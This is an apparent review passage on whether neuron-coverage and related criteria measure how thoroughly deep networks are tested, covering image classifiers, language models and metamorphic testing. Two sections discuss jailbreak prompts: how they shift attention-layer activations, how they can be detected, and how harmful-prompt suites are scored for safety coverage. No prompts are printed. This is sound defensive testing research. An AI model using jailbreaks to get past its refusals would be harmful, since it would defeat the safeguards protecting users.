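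Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs only and measured how coverage correlated with the share of inputs the network got wrong. About 74% of these correlations were not significant, and none was even moderate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random samples from one pool of images contain nearly the same number of errors. ResNet-50 gets about 32% of its photographs wrong, so a random suite of 1,000 will usually contain between 300 and 335 errors, which is too narrow a range to show much correlation with coverage.

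These experiments scored suites that already existed. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined what happens when a tool deliberately raises coverage. To existing adversarial attacks they added a regulariser, an extra term in the quantity that the attack optimises, which rewarded images for activating a more diverse set of neurons. They could then generate suites with more or less coverage and compare them on three properties:

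- **Defects:** whether the generated images succeeded in making the network fail.
- **Naturalness:** whether the images still looked like real inputs.
- **Impartiality:** whether the network's answers to the images were spread over many classes or concentrated in a few.

Higher neuron coverage led to test suites that exposed fewer defects, less natural images, and predictions that were more biased towards particular classes. The thesis version of *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, which describes extending two well-known attacks, reports this pattern for most but not all configurations.

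Part of the first result is unsurprising, because a search with an added aim has less freedom to pursue its original one and will probably cause fewer misclassifications, whatever the added aim is. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that high coverage is a bad sign in a suite collected another way. But it does count against generating inputs to raise coverage, the practice that DeepXplore and DeepTest introduced, because the inputs did not show the gain in variety that was supposed to justify it.

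*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated a different critique, by Yan and others, which compared a coverage-driven test generator with gradient-based attacks. The replication, which added a larger network and higher-resolution images, confirmed that the gradient-based attacks uncovered more defects and that retraining on their output improved robustness more. It also confirmed that networks retrained on gradient-based attacks still failed on images from the coverage-driven generator, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of failure. A tester might reasonably use both, but the benefit of adding the generator may come from how it alters images rather than from the coverage score.

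Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) offer a better defence of coverage against the correlation studies in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a crash covers very little code, while a thorough suite on a correct program covers nearly all of it and triggers no failures. A suite of only adversarial images is more like the single crashing test, so we shouldn't expect it to have high coverage. On this view, the negative correlations do not refute neuron coverage as a measure of breadth. But the papers that introduced the coverage criteria used adversarial images as evidence for them, and that evidence fails. Using neuron coverage to measure breadth also requires some evidence that it does so.

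### Does coverage measure diversity?

Yuan and colleagues tested this with suites they thought they could rank by diversity in advance. The most diverse was the CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 different photographs. The least diverse contained 10,000 copies of 100 of these photographs, each with faint random noise added. A third suite contained 100,000 such copies of 100 photographs. They expected a good criterion to give the real photographs the highest score and the 10,000 copies the lowest.

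The existing criteria mostly gave the largest suite the highest score. On ResNet-50, the real test set of 10,000 different photographs added 8.5 percentage points of k-multisection coverage (with k = 100) to what the training data had reached, while 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs added 27.0. Ordinary neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 points for the real test set and 2.52 for the copies. A tester who relied on either score would have judged the noisy copies to be the better suite.

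Yuan and colleagues also found that coverage scores depended heavily on settings. At a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training data alone activated every neuron in ResNet-50, so no later test could raise the score. The test images scored zero on boundary coverage, yet each one produced a new pattern of the ten most active neurons, so a low score might reflect only the choice of criterion.

### Does coverage track robustness?

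Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one three times, using adversarial images from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. They then calculated 25 measures for the networks, including eight kinds of coverage, which took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

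The study measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an input must be before it could alter the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At −0.29, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage is the less robust one in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if coverage had no relation to robustness.

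Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network on a given data set, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. These correlations therefore don't show whether better test suites lead to more robust networks, but they are a reason not to treat high coverage as a sign that a network is sound.

Dong and colleagues' retraining comparison comes closer to testing the original claim. For each network, they compared how much the adversarial images had raised coverage with how much retraining on those images had improved robustness. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion, and a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They cautiously suggest that repairing a network differs from repairing software. Fixing a bug changes a small part of a program, but retraining may produce what is effectively a new network with new faults. Some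 results also varied with architecture, and GoogLeNet-family networks often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

### Neural Coverage: measuring the spread of a whole layer

Despite these problems, Yuan and colleagues thought a better coverage criterion was possible. They argued that earlier criteria had measured the wrong thing, because neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are continuous. Counting neurons one at a time, as "active" or "inactive", discards most of this information. They listed eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it should account for correlations between neurons and have no thresholds for the user to set. They published their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023.

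NLC measures how widely a layer's outputs spread over the test suite. For a single neuron, the spread is the variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons, the covariance measures how far their outputs rise and fall together. In a layer l with m neurons,

NLC(l) = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nᵢ) is the variance of neuron i. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. Suppose a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The formula counts the covariance twice, once in each order, so the score is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75.

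NLC ranked the suites in the diversity experiment as Yuan and colleagues had expected. On ResNet-50, it rose by 1.03 for the real CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.47 for the 100,000 noisy copies and 0.05 for the 10,000 copies. It also ranked the suites correctly for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For that network, Yuan and colleagues made the less diverse suites by shuffling the words of 100 reviews.

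The more practical result comes from fuzzing. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test images and repeatedly blurred, rotated or otherwise changed them. They kept a changed image only if it raised the chosen coverage score. On CIFAR-10, 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced with NLC caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 from random changes. With ordinary neuron coverage, the fuzzer kept only 1,817 images, of which 1,063 caused errors, and with k-multisection coverage it kept none. On ImageNet's larger photographs, NLC produced 9,975 errors across 732 classes, compared with 6,448 errors across 595 classes for random changes.

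This comparison counts failures and includes a random baseline, which most of the earlier experiments lacked. The random fuzzer was exempt from the limits on how much an image could change, which probably helped it cause errors, so NLC's advantage on errors is convincing. But the exemption makes the comparison of how natural the images looked less fair. Kim and colleagues, who criticise much of the paper, accept this part as properly designed.

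### Why Neural Coverage cannot say when to stop

Kim and colleagues object to calling NLC a coverage criterion at all. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to introduce a rival measure, surprise adequacy.) A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds tests, since new tests cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. Variance does not have this property. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the mean is 0 and the variance is

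(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 leaves the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one and may include interesting borderline cases, yet its score is 37.5% lower.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, and their implementation updates the score only when the variance rises. The final score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +10 and −10 first, the score reaches 100 and stays there after +5 and −5. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the score reaches 25, and the other pair raises it to 62.5.

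Kim and colleagues measured this effect on real images by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are small compared with those in the diversity experiment, where the real photographs scored about 20 times as high as the same number of copies. But they would matter to a team checking whether this month's suite was 5% better than last month's.

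NLC condenses a table of covariances into one number, which causes other problems. Kim and colleagues give two three-neuron tables with the same total, so NLC gives both the same score. In one table, the first neuron is correlated with the second and the second with the third, while in the other only the first and third are correlated. NLC also gives a higher score when neurons are more correlated, although independent neurons can take a wider variety of combined values. In the two-neuron example above, setting the covariance to 0 lowers the score from 1.75 to 1.25.

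Kim and colleagues propose the determinant of the covariance table, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. In the same example, the determinant is 3 with the correlation and 4 without it, which is the more sensible order. But it is zero whenever a neuron never varies or the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, so it would need adjusting for large networks. They also acknowledge that it would not solve NLC's main problems.

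Adding up the layers also gives more weight to those with large outputs. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so a score meant to describe the whole network mostly described one layer. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Their objections to the diversity experiment are less persuasive. They chose 100 photographs to represent the range of the CIFAR-10 test set, made noisy copies, and found that the copies produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full set. They argue from this that noisy copies are not necessarily less diverse. But ten thousand copies of 100 photographs still contain only 100 scenes. They also measure diversity by activations, when the dispute is about whether activations reveal the diversity of a test suite.

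They also challenge the assumption that images with harmless perturbations make a weak test suite. They used 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with planted faults. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the mutants, and the perturbed images exposed 46. The difference is small. They also describe perturbing the original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues perturbed only 1,000 images and expected a low score partly because the suite was small.

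NLC has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide that testing is complete. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. Like the novelty measure in TensorFuzz, NLC can guide a search towards failures, and there is reasonable evidence that NLC does this well, but it does not solve the adequacy problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that future studies compare criteria on test suites that grow by adding tests to the previous version, and on faults that developers actually make, such as badly chosen training settings, instead of on adversarial images.

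### Surprise adequacy and the model's own confidence

Surprise coverage is based on a measure called surprise adequacy. To compute it, the tester records a chosen layer's activations for every training input and for the new input. In the likelihood version, the new input is surprising if few training inputs of the class that the network predicts for it have similar activations. The distance version finds the nearest training input of the predicted class, then divides the new input's distance to it by the distance from that training input to its nearest neighbour in another class. If the distances are 6 and 4, the surprise is 1.5. A value above 1 means that the new input is further from the nearest training input of its predicted class than that training input is from another class.

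To measure surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values between a lower and an upper limit into sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach.

In the fixed-size experiments by Chen and colleagues, likelihood surprise coverage did better than any criterion based on counting neurons. It had a moderate or stronger correlation with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine combinations, with values of at least 0.91 on digits and between 0.71 and 0.99 on the two driving models. It failed on harder data, where the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.19 on ImageNet and slightly negative on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' lower accuracy, because the method compares each input with training inputs from its predicted class, and these are the wrong ones when the prediction is wrong.

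The good results also depended on the upper limit, which Chen and colleagues had set at the highest surprise value of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising 10%, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for Carlini–Wagner images of digits and from 0.71 to −0.86 for FGSM images on ResNet-20. Testers need an upper limit to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic sign recognition, but they had no rule for choosing it. In the diversity experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that noisy copies usually had higher surprise coverage than the same number of real photographs. They concluded that surprise coverage measures how much a test suite differs from the training data, not how diverse it is.

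A classifier's confidence in each answer is also a warning sign, and it takes much less computation to obtain. DeepGini, the test prioritisation method mentioned earlier, scores each input as 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i. With two classes, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of about 0.04, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. People then label the highest-scoring inputs first. The calculation needs no activations or training data, and the DeepGini paper reported that the method found errors sooner than methods based on neuron coverage or surprise.

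In a 2022 replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella repeated the comparison with 32,200 trained networks. They confirmed that DeepGini did better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage, and found that even simpler scores, such as the probability of the predicted class, worked as well as DeepGini. The more elaborate measures had therefore not justified their added complexity for choosing which inputs to label. The study compared how well the measures rank individual inputs, a task that suits neuron coverage poorly. It doesn't show that a network's confidence can be used to judge when a test suite is complete.

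Confidence also has a serious weakness, because a network can be confidently wrong. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) examined this problem in a related task, estimating a network's accuracy in a new setting from a small number of labels. Its example is a hospital that has bought a network for reading scans and may need biopsies to find out the right answers.

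One method groups the inputs by confidence and labels a few from each group. The estimated accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of all inputs. Suppose 80% of scans fall in a high-confidence group, where 49 of 50 labelled scans are correct, and 20% fall in a low-confidence group, where 30 of 50 are correct. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.904. This method worked very well when the network suited the new data. The hospital most needs the test when the network doesn't suit the data, but the method's performance dropped sharply in that case because the confidence values were no longer trustworthy.

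Li and colleagues obtained more stable results from the activations of the last hidden layer. They chose a small sample whose activations had nearly the same distribution as those of all the unlabelled inputs, rather than looking for inputs that activated new neurons. This needed only about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate average accuracy equally precisely. Activations therefore do contain information that is useful for testing, but this method would be little help with rare failures. A tester who labels 300 randomly chosen inputs has only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and needing fewer labels to estimate average accuracy does not change that.

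## Is there a useful kind of coverage for language models?

Most of the evidence on neuron coverage comes from image classifiers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that works differently enough that a tester first has to decide what to count.

### Which neurons, and at which word

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Every neuron therefore produces one output per token, or 200 outputs for a 200-token prompt.

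Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, averaged each neuron's outputs over all tokens. They counted the outputs of both kinds of layer as neurons, but not the intermediate values that an attention layer uses to compute how much one token matters to another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, used only the last token of the prompt. In the models they studied, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

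These choices can change the result. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.9 on the last token of a ten-token prompt and 0.1 on the other nine. Its average is 0.18, so at a threshold of 0.25 it is inactive under the first method and active under the second. The threshold is also hard to choose, because the size of neuron outputs differs between models. Zhou and colleagues used 0.1 for their smallest model and 50 for their largest, so 50% coverage on one model can't be meaningfully compared with coverage on another.

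Some criteria take too much storage or computation to use at all. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all need each neuron's range on the training data, and running an LLM's whole training set through the model again would take too long. Ren and colleagues could keep these criteria because they worked with models adapted to small tasks, though they acknowledge that the amount of data to use was a subjective choice. They dropped sign-sign coverage, which compares inputs two at a time and would need about 12.5 million comparisons for a suite of 5,000 inputs.

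### Does coverage respond to errors in text?

Ren and colleagues studied six language models, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks and two text generation tasks. All the models date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards.

Their main experiment includes a control that the DeepGauge experiment on images lacked. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. In their example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. If coverage tracks errors, adding the second group should raise coverage much more than adding the first.

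On decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, strong activation coverage rose almost as much with the harmless alterations (21.8 percentage points) as with the ones that caused errors (22.6). Averaged over all the criteria and models, the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but nearly all of the increase came from adding more texts. The clearest exception was ordinary neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 on decoder-only models, which rose by 4.1 points with errors and 1.9 without. Even there, a tester who saw coverage rise by two points could not tell whether the new tests had found errors.

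Coverage did better at ranking test suites by diversity. Ren and colleagues compared three suites: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 slight variations on a small sample of those texts, and a larger set of such variations. As with images, they expected the different texts to score highest and the smaller set of variations lowest. Coverage produced this order in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on generation tasks. Neural Coverage, the criterion based on covariance, produced it in only 4 of 10.

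This result is nearly the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found for image classifiers. The difference may be due to the measurement as much as the models. Yuan and colleagues measured how much coverage each suite added beyond that of the training data, while Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of each suite by itself.

Even when coverage ranks test suites in the correct order, the differences can be very small. On LLaMA, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 was 60.3% for the different texts, 58.8% for the larger set of variations and 58.6% for the smaller one. A tester who had only the smallest suite and its score of 58.6% would have no reason to suspect that it was so repetitive. As Kim and colleagues argue, diversity and coverage differ, so this result does not make coverage a measure of thoroughness.

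Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects category diversity by comparing 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. A tester who has the labels can count the classes instead, but coverage could help with unlabelled texts. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which ones to label.

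They also used coverage to guide a search for errors, starting from 1,000 texts and generating 10,000 altered ones with each method:

| Guidance | Altered texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone, 15 texts in 10,000, is small enough to be chance. Using all three criteria raised the share of errors by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%, or about 29% more errors. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which the results do not support.) As with TensorFuzz and Neural Coverage, the better case for coverage is for using it to guide a search.

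### Detecting harmful queries is a different task

Zhou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it is supposed to refuse. They tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases of queries from that suite or 500 jailbreak queries. Neuron coverage in the attention layers rose by an average of 3.2% with the paraphrases and 15.2% with the jailbreaks.

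They also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreaks, keeping the suite the same size. Averaged across their figures for the four models, neuron coverage rose by about 10.7% in the attention layers but fell by about 0.5% in the feed-forward layers. A tester who counted only the feed-forward neurons would have concluded that the jailbreaks added nothing to the suite.

The increase in the attention layers shows that the activations differ, but the reason is less clear. The jailbreak queries came from a different data set and often had an unusual format, which could change the activations whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. Coverage also rose in the two models that had no safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest the unusual format as one explanation. They did not test innocent requests in the same format, which would have been an equivalent of the harmless alterations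 that Ren and colleagues used.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models and six sets of queries. For comparison, they also ran a filter based on how improbable the text was, and its accuracy averaged below 50% on every model. The classifier did less well on some queries from sources it had not been trained on. With Pythia-12B, for example, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the ordinary questions in one such set.

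This is good evidence that activations contain information about the kind of query a model has received. But a detector classifies one input at a time, while an adequacy criterion measures how thoroughly a whole test suite tests the model. If a suite contained 500 rewordings of one harmful request, a perfect detector would flag all 500, even though the suite had tested only one request.

The classifier's input also leaves out which neurons are active, information that a coverage score would need. For the smallest model, the input is 12 numbers, one count of active neurons for each block. Two queries that activate completely different neurons can have the same counts, so the classifier cannot show which parts of the model's behaviour remain untested. To support a claim about thoroughness, researchers would have to compare test suites with equal numbers of harmful queries and check whether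 the suites with higher coverage reveal more distinct failures.

### Coverage built for safety testing

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose criteria that measure only the part of a model's activity that relates to harm. They record the model's internal state in its middle layers for each prompt in a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, then use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these states vary most. They treat each direction as a safety concept. For example, the prompts that scored highest on one direction were about weapons, and those that scored highest on another were about self-harm.

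A new prompt x activates direction j by the amount

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the model's internal state for the prompt, μ is the average state over the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of the six criteria is the share of directions that at least one test activates beyond a threshold. Another is the share of pairs of directions that a single test activates together. Suppose there are four directions, and a suite has one prompt that activates the first two and another that activates the third. It covers three of the four directions, or 75%, but only one of the six possible pairs, or 17%. Counting pairs addresses the problem of the red-nosed clown.

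Wei and colleagues wanted coverage scores that rise when new harmful prompts are added to a test suite, especially ones the model fails to refuse, but not when paraphrases or harmless prompts are added. They tested whether scores behave this way on three models with two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average change in the six RACC criteria and in five older neuron-based criteria. All four additions to a given suite were the same size.

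| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The results for harmless prompts are a serious problem for the neuron criteria. A tester could raise their average more by adding everyday requests than by adding prompts that the model failed to refuse. Ordinary neuron coverage barely changed, but only because the original suite had already activated about 99% of the neurons. RACC avoids the problem, largely because its directions come from harmful prompts.

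The evidence that RACC responds to actual failures is weaker. On one of the models, Vicuna, successful prompts raised the SorryBench average by 7.63%, and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. Wei and colleagues later varied the settings on Vicuna. At the default settings, five of the six criteria rose less with successful prompts than with ordinary harmful ones on both collections. The paper's text describes the opposite pattern for several of these criteria.

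RACC tracked the variety of harms more reliably than the neuron criteria did. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 prompts that covered two, five or ten categories of harm. Compared with two categories, the average RACC score was 21% higher with five and 52% higher with ten, while scores on the neuron criteria hardly changed.

But the score depends on which harms the calibration set contains. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on only two categories. Suites of the same size scored 10% lower if one of their two categories was missing from the calibration set, and 25% lower if both were. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. But it also means that a suite will tend to score lower if it tests a kind of harm that the calibration set leaves out. A high score means that the tests cover the harms in the calibration set well, and the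 tester still has to justify the choice of those harms.

RACC looks useful for sorting large collections of prompts. Wei and colleagues made a pool from SorryBench in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless, ranked batches by how much each raised coverage, and selected the top half of the pool. On average, 70% of RACC's selection was useful. The neuron criteria's selection was 25% useful, compared with about 50% expected from random selection. All of these experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. RACC also needs access to a model's internal states, so outside testers can apply it to a closed model only if the developer gives them that access.

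### Mapping the inputs instead

A tester can also measure how widely the inputs vary, without looking inside the network. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) does this with maps whose axes are features that people can understand. For handwritten digits, one axis might be how bold the strokes are and the other how broken up they are. Each cell covers one combination of features and keeps only the image that fools the classifier most badly or, if none does, the one that comes closest to fooling it.

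The tool fills the map as follows:

1. It places some varied starting images in the cells that match their features.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and slightly changes the image in it. To keep the result looking like a digit, it adjusts the curves that make up the strokes and not individual pixels.
3. It measures the new image's features to find its cell, and calculates the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. A negative result means the classifier got the image wrong.
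4. It keeps the new image if the cell is empty or if its result is lower than that of the image already there. It then returns to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose a cell holds an image for which the classifier's confidence is 0.6 in the right digit and 0.3 in the most likely wrong one. The result is the difference, 0.3. A new image with confidences of 0.45 and 0.5 has a lower result, −0.05, so it replaces the old one. A developer can then see from the map, for example, that the classifier fails mainly on faint, broken digits, which a neuron coverage report would not show.

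The axes need checking too. Zohdinasab and colleagues asked people to rate sample inputs for each feature, then compared the ratings with the results of the formula meant to measure that feature. The correlation was 0.90 for how broken up a digit was and 0.67 for boldness, but only 0.05 for smoothness, so a map that used the smoothness formula would have had a mislabeled axis. This comparison directly tests construct validity, and the papers introducing neuron coverage had no such test. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that good features and formulas can be difficult to find when a system's inputs and outputs are complex, as a language model's are.

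The share of cells filled is also an unreliable score, because the map grows as the tool discovers new values. In their example, the first input creates a map with one cell, and a second input with very different features expands it to 12. Adding a test therefore lowers the share filled from 100% to 17%, the same fault that Kim and colleagues found in Neural Coverage. Fixing the range of each axis in advance would prevent this.

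Another approach is to learn the features with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and to rebuild the input from them. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposes dividing each variable's range into sections and counting how many combinations of sections the tests reach. With ten variables and three sections each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Counting combinations for only two variables at a time reduces this to 405. People don't have to design the features, but they also can't control what the features mean, so a combination that no test reaches may be hard to interpret. Researchers also use latent variables to generate new tests, as in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

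Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, checked whether this kind of coverage is related to finding faults in image classifiers. They found a strong relationship, but its shape varied widely between networks, so a score of 80% might indicate a good test suite for one network and a poor one for another. They therefore used each network's training data to work out how to convert its coverage score into the share of faults detected. For latent-space coverage, the typical error in the predicted share was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the error with a mutation score. Coverage of inputs can therefore support a claim about faults, but only after calibration on the particular model, and an LLM has no simple equivalent of a labelled training set for this.

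### What a grid of safety tests can show

The natural map for safety tests of language models is a grid whose axes might be the topic of the request, the tactic or style of the prompt, and the scenario in which the model is working. SorryBench is a one-axis version that sorts more than 400 harmful prompts into 44 categories.

A grid is easy to read, and its coverage has a definite maximum. It shows which combinations are untested. With enough tests in each cell, it also shows whether a model fails more often in some cells than in others. Suppose a grid has 10 topics, 8 tactics and 5 scenarios. Testing every combination once takes 400 prompts. As few as 80 can cover every pair of values, such as each topic with each tactic, but they will miss many failures that occur only when a particular topic, tactic and scenario are combined.

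Filling a cell does not show that the model is safe there. SorryBench has roughly ten prompts per category. If a model would fail on 5% of the possible prompts in a category, ten randomly chosen prompts have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the problem. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 59 prompts per cell, or 23,600 for the 400-cell grid. These figures assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the cell. If another language model writes them, they may resemble each other, and some may not belong in the cell.

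The grid also cannot reveal an axis that its designers left out. If every test is a single message, for example, a full grid gives no information about failures that appear only after a long conversation. Testers can look for missing axes by sampling real conversations and counting how many do not fit anywhere in the grid.

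## How can a test find errors when nobody has labelled the right answer?

A coverage score, whether of neurons or of a grid of prompts, shows only which tests a tester has run. The tester still needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the system's answers were right. When there is no oracle, metamorphic testing compares the system's answers with each other instead.

### Checking one answer against another

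Suppose a program that calculates sines returns −0.5366 for sin(12). Few people could tell whether that is correct. But sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on −12 and expect 0.5366. If it returns 0.5412, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know which answer is wrong.

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call the first run the source test and the second the follow-up test. Many relations have the form

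p(f(x)) = g(p(x))

where p is the program, f is the change to the input and g is the matching change to the output. In the sine example, f and g both reverse the sign. Other relations are inequalities. For instance, adding a word to a web search should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the search engine passed.

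*Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, also sought to make use of tests that a program had passed, which testers usually had no further use for. Testers can use a passed test to choose what to test next. One of the report's examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the number. The faulty version skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place, but the program finds neither.

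Some relations hold only under certain conditions. For example, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A if every street is two-way, but the lengths can differ if the map has one-way streets. Satisfying a relation is also only weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x). A relation reveals a fault only if the fault makes the outputs of the two runs inconsistent with each other.

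Segura and colleagues can treat every violation as a fault because a correct program must satisfy their relations. The relations for a steering model are only approximately true.

### DeepTest's rule for steering errors

DeepTest uses coverage-guided search only to choose which altered photographs to keep. It uses a separate rule to determine which of the resulting steering angles count as errors.

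Tian and colleagues used nine kinds of image change: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, slanting, rotation, blurring, artificial fog and artificial rain. They tested three driving models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a contest run by Udacity, an online education company.

The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. But a driver can safely take a bend at slightly different angles, so this would produce many false alarms, while a very loose relation would miss real errors. As a compromise, Tian and colleagues accept the model's answer on a changed image if

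(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the angle the human driver chose for the original photograph, and θₜᵢ is the model's angle for the changed one. MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original photographs, the average of the squared differences between its angles and the driver's. The tester chooses λ, and a higher λ allows larger errors.

This rule needs a human label for every original photograph, but it still saves a lot of labelling because one label can serve for dozens of altered copies. It compares the model's answer on each altered copy with the driver's answer, not with the model's answer on the original, so some of the errors it finds may have nothing to do with the change. For example, if a model is 15 degrees off in sunshine and 15 degrees off in artificial rain, the rule can count an error in the rain even though the rain made no difference. At λ = 1, the limit is the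 average squared error on the original photographs, so some of those would fail the test too.

Tian and colleagues added a filter because some changes alter the right answer. After a photograph is rotated by 30 degrees, the driver's original steering angle may no longer be correct. For each of the seven simpler kinds of change, they counted errors only if the model's mean squared error on all the images changed that way stayed within a margin ε of its error on the originals. They did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the images from the guided search.

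The filter uses the tested model's own average error to decide whether a change is fair. If slight blurring made the model steer badly on nearly every image, its average error would rise sharply and the filter would discard blurring. The rule would then catch only scattered failures and miss the most widespread ones.

### How the tolerance determines the number of errors

Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, with angles divided by 25 degrees, the maximum, so that they lie between −1 and 1. At λ = 5, the largest error the rule allows is

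√(5 × 0.06) × 25° ≈ 13.7°

The table gives this limit for several values of λ, with the number of errors reported for all three models together. The figures for simple changes use ε = 0.03.

| λ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
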